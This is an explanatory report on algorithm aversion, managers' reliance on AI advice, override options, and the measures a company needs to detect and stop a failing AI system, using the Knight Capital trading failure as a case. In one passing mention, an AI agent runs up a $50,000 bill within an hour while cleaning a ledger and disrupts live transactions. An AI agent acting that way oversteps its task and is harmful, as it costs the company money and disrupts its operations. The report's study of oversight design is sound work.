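For the whole group, the difference just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The estimated difference is 13 percentage points, but the data are compatible with values from roughly zero to 27. The difference was much larger among the business students (p = 0.008), and Filiz and colleagues suggest that these students may be more familiar with this kind of decision.

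That may be right, but the last row of the table is a reason for caution. Subtracting the business students leaves 51 others, who chose the consultant slightly less often at high stakes. In so small a group, the reversal could easily be chance, but the whole effect still comes from the business students, while the hypothesis was about everyone. The two p-values also come from slightly different versions of the same test. Judging by the counts, the 0.008 includes a small-sample correction that the 0.056 lacks. With that correction, the p-value for all 150 students would be about 0.085. The experiment makes it likely that higher stakes reduce reliance, but it needs repeating with more people.

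A successful decision earned the student €1, so choosing the program was worth 70 cents on average and choosing the consultant 60 cents. For the imaginary company, the difference grows with the stakes. If a right decision earns €10,000 and a wrong one loses €10,000, following the program is worth €4,000 on average (0.7 × €10,000 − 0.3 × €10,000) and following the consultant €2,000. If the gain or loss is €10 million, the figures are €4 million and €2 million, so preferring the consultant costs the company €2 million on average instead of €2,000.

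If failure would destroy the company, relying on the program carries a 30% chance of ruin, and relying on the consultant carries a 40% chance. A very cautious company should therefore prefer the program even more strongly than a bold one does.

The students, however, had hardly anything to lose. Their average age was 22.5, and the reward stayed at €1 whether the story was about a minor decision or the end of the company. The 23 who chose the consultant at high stakes gave up a combined €2.30 in expected reward. A director whose company fails may lose her job, which could make her weigh the odds more carefully or prefer a human adviser even more strongly. In their earlier paper, the researchers guessed that a larger reward would change little, but left this for others to test.

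The advisers' descriptions may also have mattered. The instructions called the consultant "experienced and highly respected" but the program only "specialized". Both groups of students read the same descriptions, so the wording alone can't explain the gap between them, but a good reputation may have seemed more valuable when a company's survival was at risk. The students also had to follow their chosen adviser completely, whereas a real manager can usually adjust a recommendation.

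### What managers accept

Research on managers has mostly measured what they find acceptable rather than what they choose. In *Do managers accept artificial intelligence?*, Gieselmann, Erdsiek and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,025 participants who all had management experience. Participants read short descriptions of AI tools in different parts of a company. The tools ranged from ones that only monitored information to ones that carried out decisions by themselves. Lau, in *Human Resources, Non-Human Decisions*, explains that three of the experiments compared human resources with finance and the fourth compared human resources with marketing.

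Managers saw AI as riskier in human resources than in finance or marketing, and were less willing to invest in it there. Acceptance also fell when the AI carried out decisions without prior human control. According to Lau, this drop occurred regardless of business area, and the chief executives and department heads in the fourth experiment showed the same two patterns as other managers.

These experiments varied the AI's authority separately from the subject of the decision, which the executive surveys could not do. The drop comes when a system starts taking actions itself instead of proposing them for a person to approve. Its size is less clear. Lau calls the decline sharp, but the researchers write in their abstract only that the results "suggest" one, and they give no effect sizes there. Gieselmann and colleagues have published the data for all four experiments, so others can check.

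It is less clear whether stakes explain the difference between business areas. A bad marketing campaign can cost a company far more than a bad decision about one employee's training, so managers who cared only about money would not obviously see human resources as the riskiest place for AI. They may give extra weight to harm to individuals, which any sensible definition of stakes would include. But Lau also relays explanations that have little to do with stakes, such as the belief that personnel work needs empathy and the worry that it involves sensitive personal data. The same difficulty arises in the 2023 experiment with the six services.

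FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* reports that employees in an experiment used an algorithm less for decisions about people than for decisions about objects. When the researchers explained the algorithm, employees used it almost equally for both, with no change in how much they used it for decisions about objects. The explanation didn't change how much the decisions affected people, so the stakes alone can't account for the original reluctance. Some of it probably came from not knowing how the algorithm reached its answers.

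Managers don't want to exclude machines from important decisions. *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making* (Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues, 2021) studied how much weight managers would give a machine beside a human. Managers' acceptance rose as the human's share of the weight grew to about 70%, then levelled off, so they were content for the machine to have roughly 30%.

The effect of giving the machine a 30% share depends on the kind of decision. If a manager would spend $10 million on a new warehouse and the machine recommends $14 million, a 70:30 split gives $11.2 million. If they disagree about whether to build the warehouse at all, the manager's 70% always decides. Many of a company's largest decisions are yes-or-no, and in those the managers' preferred split could leave the machine with no influence unless its recommendation changes the manager's mind.

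### Executives who receive AI advice

Averages like these hide large differences between people. *New Research Identifies Ideal AI System Types for Managers*, Florida Atlantic University's account of the research, suggests that risk-averse managers will be happier with predictable systems that leave them some control, while others may do better with systems that learn and act by themselves.

Meissner and Keding found such differences even when executives received identical advice. Their MIT Sloan Management Review article, *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, describes how they told 140 senior US executives that an AI system had recommended investing in a technology that could open up new business. They then asked the executives how likely they were to invest and how much they would commit.

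Given the same AI recommendation, some executives invested up to 18% more than others, depending on their decision-making style. Analytical executives were reluctant to give up control to a system they couldn't fully understand, and Meissner and Keding warn that such people can overrate their own judgement. Executives who tend to put decisions off were happy to let the AI decide. Others treated its advice as one source among several.

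The stakes were the same for everyone, so the study can't show what happens when they rise. The published description also mentions no group that received the same recommendation from a person, so part of the 18% could reflect a general appetite for investment rather than an attitude to AI. But the study suggests another way to read the Ostfalia result. The drop from 83% to 69% may come from about one person in seven changing their answer at high stakes while the rest are unaffected, rather than from everyone becoming a little warier.

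Executives can also rely on AI too much, as *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) shows in an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Participants looked at a recent price chart for the chip company Nvidia and privately forecast what its share price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

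Participants who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' second forecasts proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while people in the discussion groups became less likely to do so.

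ChatGPT had no live market data in the experiment, and neither account specifies which version was used. Newer models have since replaced those available when the article appeared in July 2025, so the experiment is poor evidence of how well AI can forecast share prices today. It is better evidence of how AI advice affects executives' confidence.

The accuracy result depended on one share in one month. If Nvidia's price had jumped, the optimists would have looked like the better forecasters. The changes in the forecasts don't depend on what the price did next. The decimals are a weaker sign of overconfidence, since an executive who entered $143.27 may have copied ChatGPT's figure. One group also worked alone while the other had company, so the source of advice wasn't the only difference between them. Çelebi mentions that people in a group moderated extreme views to avoid looking naive. A third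 group that reconsidered alone, without AI, would have helped to separate these effects.

The executives became more confident after consulting a tool that made their forecasts worse, whereas many of the Ostfalia students turned down a tool they knew to be better. Advising everyone to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would make one of these mistakes worse.

### Is caution at high stakes a mistake?

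Filiz and colleagues call their finding the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people avoid the algorithm most often when avoiding it does the most damage. The name fits their experiment, since even a cautious student who wants the company to survive has no reason to choose the adviser who fails more often. But the students knew both success rates exactly, faced a single decision and answered to nobody, which is rarely true of an executive making a high-stakes decision.

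Filiz and colleagues acknowledged in their 2023 paper that people outside the laboratory would have to learn from experience when to rely on an algorithm. Even so, to justify choosing the consultant, an executive needs some reason to think the program will do worse than its record. Uncertainty about the program's accuracy isn't enough by itself. If the program is equally likely to be right 60% or 80% of the time, its expected accuracy is still 70%, which is what matters for a single decision.

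High-stakes decisions are often unusual, so a program's past accuracy may not carry over to them. Suppose the program was right 70% of the time on ordinary decisions, but this one involves a kind of market it has never dealt with. If its accuracy is equally likely to stay at 70% or fall to 45%, its expected accuracy is 57.5%, which is lower than the consultant's 60%. The consultant may never have dealt with such a market either, so the choice depends on whose accuracy would fall further. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı and colleagues describe human decision-makers as flexible and adaptive but limited in how much they can process. On that view, a consultant should have the advantage when a decision is unfamiliar, and a program when it is familiar but involves many factors.

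Large decisions are also rare, so a company has few past cases from which to judge an adviser. If a program has been right in 14 of 20 acquisitions, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. If it has been right on 700 of 1,000 stock orders, the range is about 67% to 73%. A company can therefore learn within weeks whether to trust a stock-ordering system, but may never learn this about a system that advises on acquisitions. Even if the company thinks the acquisitions system is probably better than its consultants, it can reasonably try the system on smaller deals first, which the students could not do.

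A success rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. In the Ostfalia experiment, a failure had the same consequences whether the advice came from the consultant or the program. Suppose instead that the consultant's mistakes cost €1 million each and the program's cost €2 million, because the program sometimes misses something that any person would notice. The expected loss would then be €400,000 with the consultant and €600,000 with the program, even though the program is wrong less often. An executive who has seen a generally good system make one absurd mistake may have this risk in mind.

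Errors that occur together create a different problem, because they can make a more accurate adviser more dangerous. Say a company has to decide whether to expand each of its ten plants, and it can survive six wrong decisions but not seven. If ten consultants work independently and each is right 60% of the time, the chance of seven or more mistakes is about 5%. If the company instead uses one program that is right 70% of the time, but whose answers all depend on the same assumption, the program could be either right about every plant or wrong about every plant. It would then have a 30% chance of ruining the company. This is an extreme case, and consultants can share faulty assumptions too, especially if they work for the same firm.

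Some evidence suggests that language models repeat their mistakes on financial questions. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper published by Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with three ways of asking for recommendations and found recurring reasoning failures, including financial misconceptions and reliance on outdated information. Models have improved since March 2026, but a mistake that recurs within a model can still reach everyone who relies on that model.

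An AI system can also make the same errors as the person it advises. A Princeton (2026) summary of a talk by Clifton Green mentions earlier evidence that language models extrapolate much as people do, expecting good news to continue. Green and his co-authors then tested three models, all now superseded, for extrapolation, optimism and overconfidence in forecasts of share returns. If an executive already expects a rising share to keep rising, and the AI makes the same assumption, its agreement is little evidence that she is right, though it may still feel like a second opinion. Çelebi gives extrapolation from Nvidia's past rise as one likely reason why ChatGPT made the executives more optimistic.

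Blame can make caution sensible for an executive even when it is bad for the company. In the earlier example, the consultant fails 40% of the time and the program 30%. Suppose that a board would dismiss a director in a quarter of cases if she failed after following a respected consultant's advice, but in half of cases if she failed after following a computer. Her chance of losing her job is 10% with the consultant (40% × 25%) and 15% with the program (30% × 50%). Choosing the consultant protects her but raises the company's risk of failure by ten percentage points. Her choice need not reflect algorithm aversion, because she may believe everything she has heard about the program's accuracy.

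Fear of blame can also make executives more willing to rely on AI. Meissner and Keding warn that some executives treat an AI recommendation as personal insurance in case something goes wrong. The scenario experiment in *Do managers trust AI?* suggests that managers may use AI to avoid comparison with their peers or other experts. The consulting firm BCG studied AI tools that companies present as employees. According to BCG's Kropp, people who worked with these tools felt able to shift accountability to the technology, although "some human person has to be responsible for that process" (Fortune, 2026).

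If the board in the example would dismiss the director for only 10% of her failures when following the program's advice, her risk of dismissal with the program would be 3%. Even if the program were right only 40% of the time, her risk would be 6%, below the 10% she faces with the consultant, so she would have a reason to follow the worse adviser. Her interests match the company's only if the board is equally likely to dismiss her for a failure whichever adviser she followed.

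## Does the option to override make managers rely on AI more?

People rely on an algorithm considerably more when they can change its answers, and how much they can change them makes little difference. Most of the evidence comes from students and online workers doing forecasting tasks, so it is less certain that managers behave the same way. The evidence also shows only that an override makes people more willing to use a system, which it could do without preventing any harm.

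### The test-score experiments

The Ostfalia students in the experiments on stakes had to follow one adviser completely. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied what happens when people can follow an algorithm but make some changes to its forecasts. In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real American high school students on a maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

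Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was 5 percentiles or less. The bonus fell by $1 for every further 5 percentiles and disappeared above 25. Following the model exactly would earn about $2. Three of the four groups had to choose in advance between their own forecasts and the model's. When the choice was all or nothing, only 32% chose the model. In a group that could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts, 73% chose it. In a group that could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. The fourth group saw each of the model's forecasts and could change it freely.

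All three groups that could make changes had smaller errors and earned more than the all-or-nothing group, which couldn't. This was because more people in the all-or-nothing group relied on their own judgement, which was worse than the model's, not because the other groups were better forecasters.

The second experiment tested how much control people need before they will choose the model. Among 816 online participants, 47% chose it when they couldn't change its forecasts. The share was 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. With about 200 people in each group, the true effect of tightening the limit from 10 to 2 could plausibly be anywhere from a 12-point drop to a 6-point rise, so a moderate effect remains possible. Participants used only part of the control they had. Those with a limit of 10 changed forecasts by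 5 percentiles on average, and those with a limit of 2 changed them by 1.3.

The option to adjust forecasts also makes people more willing to use another person's forecasts. In a further study, Dietvorst and his co-authors offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of the model's. When participants could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, the share who chose the person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's rose from 46% to 69%.

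People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, so a third experiment had two rounds. In the first, the researchers assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or change them freely. Everyone then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round. More than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some form. Among those who had been able to change its forecasts, 30% now chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Having some control apparently made people more willing to give it up. However, the people who couldn't change the forecasts had made none of their own in the first round, so they hadn't seen how inaccurate these would have been.

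### Replications

In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, the Ostfalia group (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment by asking 157 students to forecast the price of an imaginary share, with optional help from a program. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 online participants to forecast hourly bike rentals. Both studies found an increase of more than 20 points.

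| Experiment | Chose the algorithm when they couldn't change it | Chose it when they could make limited changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | 32% | 73% (10 of 20 forecasts); 76% (up to 10 percentiles) |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second experiment | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 44% | 69% (up to €5, on an average price of €100) |
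| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% (up to 50 bikes, on an average of 190) |

Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants charts of how their model worked. The share who chose the model rose only from 60% to 64%, which could easily be due to chance. A company that wants its staff to use a system may therefore achieve more by giving them a small amount of control than by explaining how the system works.

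Control over an algorithm's inputs seems to matter less than control over its output, though the evidence is weaker. A third group of the Ostfalia students could choose how much weight the program gave to market sentiment, but could not change its forecasts. In this group, 58% chose the program, which was not significantly more than the 44% who chose it without any control. But the gap between 58% and the 69% who chose it when they could change its forecasts could also be due to chance. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes a similar experiment by Cheng and Chouldechova, in which people became less averse to an algorithm if they could adjust its output or influence its process, but not if they could alter its inputs.

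Control doesn't always increase trust. In *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023), adolescents who could make a learning platform's exercises easier or harder reported no more trust in the platform than those who couldn't. The forecasting experiments measured reliance rather than reported trust.

Neither Dietvorst et al. nor the two replications recruited managers or varied the stakes, and the largest bonus was €12. An override might matter more in a serious decision, because people are more reluctant to hand such decisions to an AI. It might also matter less, because being able to change a forecast by 2% is little comfort if the company could fail.

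### Workers who could ignore the algorithm

In most workplaces, people can already ignore an algorithm's advice. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, ran a field experiment at a company with drinks vending machines around Tokyo. Every week, an algorithm recommended which products to stock in each machine and learned from the sales. It increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because on average the workers didn't follow it, even though they had incentives to increase sales. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) reports that workers mainly gave the extra work as their reason, and that the best performers were the most likely to ignore the advice.

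These workers had more power to override than anyone in the ±2 group, yet they relied on the algorithm less. Following the model took no effort in the laboratory, but restocking a machine with different drinks takes time, and the option to override can't remove workers' reluctance to do that extra work.

Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict how well new products would sell, and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting estimates. Workers, especially high performers, became more willing to follow the algorithm, although a later HKUST summary (2023) describes the overall effect as slight. They may have felt that their knowledge was now respected. But an algorithm that starts from a worker's forecasts also tends to recommend what she would have done anyway, so some of the extra compliance may simply have been agreement. The Ostfalia students could only choose between four settings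 for a single factor, and this much smaller influence may be why their control over inputs had no clear effect.

When the vending machine workers did adopt the algorithm, they avoided it on the busiest machines, where a poor choice of drinks would presumably lose the most sales. This fits the idea that reliance falls as the stakes rise, although Kawaguchi did not test that idea experimentally.

Taking control away can also increase reliance. Cao and colleagues, in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, studied sales workers who booked teachers for potential customers. For a time, one group could book only through an algorithm, and these workers continued to use it more after the restriction ended. When free to choose, workers had tended to give the algorithm the least promising customers, which left them with a poor impression of it. This result seems to conflict with the third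 test-score experiment, in which people who had been forced to use the model were less likely to choose it unchanged. However, forced use could correct the sales workers' earlier impression of the algorithm, and most of the test-score participants still chose the model in some form.

### Approving what an agent does

Recent research on AI agents suggests that people want a similar arrangement, although it mostly records preferences. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 people in the US, whose written answers favoured agents that do much of a task while a person keeps approval or the final say. Students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave an agent a lot of freedom in low-stakes work but wanted to confirm anything irreversible that other people would see. When they regretted delegating, they objected to unauthorised actions rather than incorrect output.

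This resembles managers' dislike of AI that acts without prior human control. It also suggests that people value the approval step for its own sake as well as for catching mistakes. But neither study shows that adding an approval step makes people delegate more. Showing that would require an experiment like Dietvorst's with an AI agent.

### A token override

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its estimates by at most 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, although the smaller limit could prevent much less harm. Someone who always adjusted in the right direction could roughly halve the model's average error of 17.5 percentiles with a limit of 10, but could reduce it only to about 15.5 with a limit of 2. If the model was wrong by 40 percentiles, someone with the smaller limit would still be wrong by at least 38. If willingness to use a system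 depends so little on what an override can do, an override that does nothing might increase it just as much, as long as people believe that it works.

Dietvorst and his co-authors did not test an override with no effect, and they note that fewer people might have accepted a limit of 1 percentile. The closest evidence comes from *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings*, in which people were more satisfied with their social media news feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. However, being satisfied with a news feed is very different from letting software pay suppliers.

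*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* is evidence against the idea that the option to override makes managers rely on AI more. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances. Many people may therefore recognize when a choice makes no difference, such as one between lottery tickets with identical odds. Recognizing an ineffective stop button is harder, because a finance director can't tell by looking at it whether it works.

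In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, Simmons predicts that people would be more willing to ride in a self-driving car if there were some difficult and unusual way to take control, even if nobody had ever needed it. Gubaydullina and colleagues go further and suggest giving users only the illusion of control, to get more people to use an algorithm without making its forecasts worse.

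Average error across the whole group was €16.18 when students couldn't change the program's forecasts and €15.14 when they could. It fell because more students used the program, even though their changes made its forecasts slightly worse (€13.52 instead of €13.40). If a fake control had attracted the same users, the group's average error would have been slightly lower still, at about €15.06. The program was never going to fail badly in this study, but if it had, students with a fake control couldn't have corrected its forecasts.

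### An override's effects on trust and safety

The option to override an AI system can make people trust it enough to delegate to it, depending on what they believe about the override. It can also limit the damage when the system is wrong, but only if someone notices the error, can act in time, and improves the decision.

Suppose a finance director has 600 invoices to pay each month. If she can't override the AI system, she lets it pay 200 and gives the other 400 to her clerks, who make mistakes on 2%. If she can override it, she feels safe enough to let it pay 500. The table shows the expected number of uncorrected mistakes, based on invented figures.

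| The system's error rate | No override, 200 invoices delegated | Override that catches nothing, 500 delegated | Override that catches 80% of the system's errors, 500 delegated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (normal month) | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 10% (the system is failing) | 28 | 52 | 12 |

In a normal month, the useless override appears to work. Mistakes fall from 10 to 7 because the system is more accurate than the clerks, but the director may give the override some of the credit and might then delegate the last 100 invoices too. Her trust can keep growing for as long as the system works, even though the override hasn't been tested. When the system starts to fail, the company has 52 mistakes instead of 28, because the override led her to delegate more and then caught none of the mistakes.

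In the same interview, Massey describes a similar pattern at graduate schools he worked with. The schools could change a model's ranking of applicants as much as they liked. They were sceptical at first, but over time came to use the ranking almost unchanged. That may have been sensible if the ranking was good, but the fact that they could still change it did not show that they would notice a bad one.

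Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured both effects in one experiment. They gave 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, the American test-score task and a choice between forecasts from an algorithm and forecasts from another person. Participants knew that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the forecasts unchanged and 73% of the time when they could adjust them. But the option to adjust raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants adjusted the forecasts with the largest errors less often than those with smaller errors (60% versus 64%), and by smaller amounts.

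The increase from 66% to 73% is less certain than its p-value of 0.01 suggests. Each person made four choices, and the p-value matches what one would get by treating every choice as independent. The groups also differed in more than the ability to adjust, because people who could adjust knew they would receive their preferred source only 60% of the time.

Participants saw the same nine facts as the algorithm and got no feedback, which makes their failure to catch large errors less surprising. They had little chance of recognising a student whose score was unusual for someone with that profile. A finance director who can phone the packaging firm about its new bank details has information that the system lacks, so her override has a better chance of preventing a loss.

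## What must a company have in place to detect and override a failing AI system?

To detect and override a failing AI system, a company needs a measure of failure with a threshold that sets off an alarm, a person who receives the alarm, and authority for that person to act without asking anyone. It also needs a technical way to stop the system, a way to repair what the system has already done, another way to do the work while the system is stopped, and a rule for restarting it. These parts depend on one another, so an alarm is useless if nobody reads it, and a stop button is little help to a clerk who must wait for a director's permission to press it.

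Very little of this is specific to AI, and one of the best-documented failures did not involve AI. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. Its software followed fixed instructions, but like many AI agents, it acted too fast for people to keep up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later investigated how Knight's staff had tried to stop it.

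### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One part of its software, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them and nobody checked the installation.

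The eighth server still held an old trading function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so on the morning of 1 August, orders with that setting activated the old function on the eighth server. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders.

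The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

### What each minute costs

A simple model shows how the loss from a failure depends on the speed of the response:

L = r(t1 + t2 + t3) + F

Here L is the total loss and r is the loss per minute while the faulty system runs. The company takes t1 minutes to detect the failure, t2 to authorise a stop and t3 to carry it out. F is irreversible harm that a faster stop would not have prevented, such as a payment sent to a fraudster before anyone could have noticed a problem.

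At Knight, the three times added up to about 45 minutes. If F was zero and the losses built up evenly, r was $460 million ÷ 45, or about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $102 million if trading had stopped after 10 minutes, which is $358 million less than it did lose. A five-minute phone call to ask for permission would have added about $51 million to the loss.

The $102 million is only a rough guide, because the losses probably did not build up evenly. The final figure also depended on the prices at which Knight closed the positions it had accumulated. One attempt to fix the fault sent more orders through the faulty code. If that attempt came after 20 minutes and tripled the rate of loss (both figures are invented), the first 10 minutes would have cost only $48 million. But Knight had received the 212 orders before the market opened, which may have concentrated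 the losses at the start.

Most companies lose money far more slowly. The agent that ran up a $50,000 bill in under an hour while cleaning a ledger cost its company at least $830 a minute, not counting the live transactions it disrupted. A company can afford a ten-minute delay with a system like that, though the delay would be annoying.

In this model, a stop button is the wrong safeguard when nearly all of the harm is in F. If a finance director's payment system sends $40,000 to a fraudster's account, for example, cutting the response time from an hour to a minute saves almost nothing, so she needs a person to approve such payments before they go out. If the system instead makes thousands of small mistakes, most of the harm is in r(t1 + t2 + t3), and a quick stop can prevent much of it.

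### Measuring failure and setting off an alarm

A company that has no measure of failure learns that a system is failing from its customers or its financial losses. At Knight, an internal system began sending a group of employees emails at 8:01 a.m., 97 in all, that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it lost any money. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

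Knight's main risk monitor had similar weaknesses. It showed the firm's positions but not the limits on them, so whoever was watching had to know the limits by heart. It sent no automatic alerts, and when trading was heavy it ran late and gave inaccurate reports. Senior employees saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position was coming from. The SEC suggests a much simpler measure, comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Knight's router took in 212 orders and sent out millions, so even a crude comparison would have set off an alarm.

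AI mistakes are often harder to count because a wrong recommendation can look like a right one. The company usually has to check a sample by hand and decide how many mistakes justify an alarm. Suppose a payment system handles 125 invoices a week, and a clerk thoroughly checks a random 50. The system normally makes mistakes on 1% of invoices, but on 10% when it is failing. The table shows how different alarm thresholds would perform.

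| The alarm goes off when the clerk finds | False alarms in a normal year | Chance of an alarm in the first week of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or more mistakes | About 21 | 99% |
| 2 or more | 4 or 5 | 97% |
| 3 or more | Fewer than 1 | 89% |
| 5 or more | Almost none | 57% |

A threshold of two looks sensible. It would lead to four or five unnecessary investigations a year, whereas each week of undetected failure would add about 11 mistakes to the usual one or so. A threshold of one would give slightly more protection, but after 20 false alarms the staff might not act on the next one, just as Knight's employees didn't act on their emails. A threshold of five would leave a good chance of missing the failure for a week or more.

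An overall error rate can also hide a failure in the most dangerous cases. If the payment system in the earlier example fell from 80% to 40% accuracy on invoices with new bank details, its overall accuracy would fall only from 98% to 96%, because these are one invoice in twenty. The company should therefore measure accuracy on these invoices separately and check a larger share of them.

The AI system's own confidence is a poor substitute for these checks because it may not drop when the system starts making errors, such as misreading invoices. Dixon (2026) argues in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* that an organisation's trust should depend mainly on evidence from outside the system.

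### Who receives the alarm

The company also has to decide who must respond. Knight's emails went to a group, and everyone in a group can assume that someone else is handling the problem. Naming one person on duty and a deputy is safer, especially if the system runs at night or at weekends.

That person also has to be able to do the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Sterz and others to list four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions (she can't be exhausted or drunk, for example) and the motivation to do the job well. A company can easily meet some of these conditions and miss others. An IT engineer on the night shift may be able to disconnect a payment system but not know what a suspicious invoice looks like, while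 an accounts clerk may spot the invoice but have no access to the controls.

Faas and colleagues also ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer idea of their responsibilities and of the system's strengths and weaknesses. The workshops were small and did not test whether better information led people to catch more mistakes. But the participants' complaint is reasonable, and an alarm that points to a particular kind of invoice is much more useful to an overseer than an instruction to watch everything.

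### Authority to stop without asking

An overseer who has to ask for permission lengthens t2, possibly by hours. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, they looked for the cause first, as engineers naturally do, while the router went on trading at a loss of $10 million a minute.

The person on duty should often stop a system even when she thinks it is probably working. Suppose an evening clerk sees a warning about a payment agent and thinks there is a one in five chance that it is failing. A failure would cost $800 a minute, and she would need an hour to reach the finance director. Waiting would cost an average of $9,600 (0.2 × $800 × 60). If pausing the agent for that hour costs $1,000 in late fees and overtime, she should pause it, even though four times out of five it will have been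 working. She should pause it whenever the chance of failure is above about 2%.

An employee probably won't pause a failing AI system if her manager reprimands her after the first false alarm. A company can reduce this problem with a written rule that anyone on duty may pause the system in good faith, but only a senior manager may restart it. Restarting requires more authority because a mistaken restart may do much more harm than a mistaken pause usually does. The rule would not suit a system that is dangerous to interrupt, such as one that controls a chemical process.

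For cases where staff disagree with a single AI recommendation, Deloitte, which sells advice on AI, recommends building override privileges and escalation paths into the system and logging every disagreement. It cites the insurer Liberty Mutual, whose claims adjusters can override AI suggestions. One leader there says the real question about an AI system is who gets to disagree with it and how fast.

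The fastest systems need an automatic stop, because even a clerk with full authority is too slow. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the $6.65 billion in positions built up evenly, they passed $2 million in about one second. A limit that low might have halted trading on ordinary days, so Knight would have had to adjust it. But Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, which suggests technology was not the obstacle.

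### Pausing, revoking access or restoring an earlier version

People with the authority to stop an AI system also need a technical way to do it, and companies have several. Pausing the system prevents new actions and leaves everything else as it was. Revoking access removes the passwords and permissions the system uses to act in other software. Restoring an earlier version replaces the system with one that used to work.

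Pausing is usually the safest first step, because it works even if nobody knows the cause. Restoring an earlier version only helps if the latest change caused the problem and the earlier version is sound. During the crisis, Knight's staff mistakenly removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This brought back Power Peg on those servers too, and further orders then set it off there. If they had disconnected the router first, the same mistake would have been harmless until somebody tried to restart the router.

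Restoring an earlier version of an AI system can be harder still, because the failure could come from a change to the model, its instructions, the data it can look up or the software it can use. If the company rents the model from a supplier, the earlier version may no longer be available. NIST, the US government's standards institute, suggests that companies verify their contingency plans for important AI systems, including those from third parties.

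Practice drills are the only reliable way to find out whether all this works. A finance director could slip a few fake invoices with changed bank details into the queue and time how long her staff take to notice the problem, decide to stop the system and stop it. This would give her measured values for t1, t2 and t3. But drills carry some risk. In October 2011, Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data to quote prices. The mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million.

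### Why an agent is harder to stop than a scoring model

A scoring model produces a number or a category, such as a loan applicant's credit score, and people or other software decide what to do with it. A bank can stop the model by no longer using its scores. The damage comes from lending decisions already made, which the bank can find if it has kept a record of the scores.

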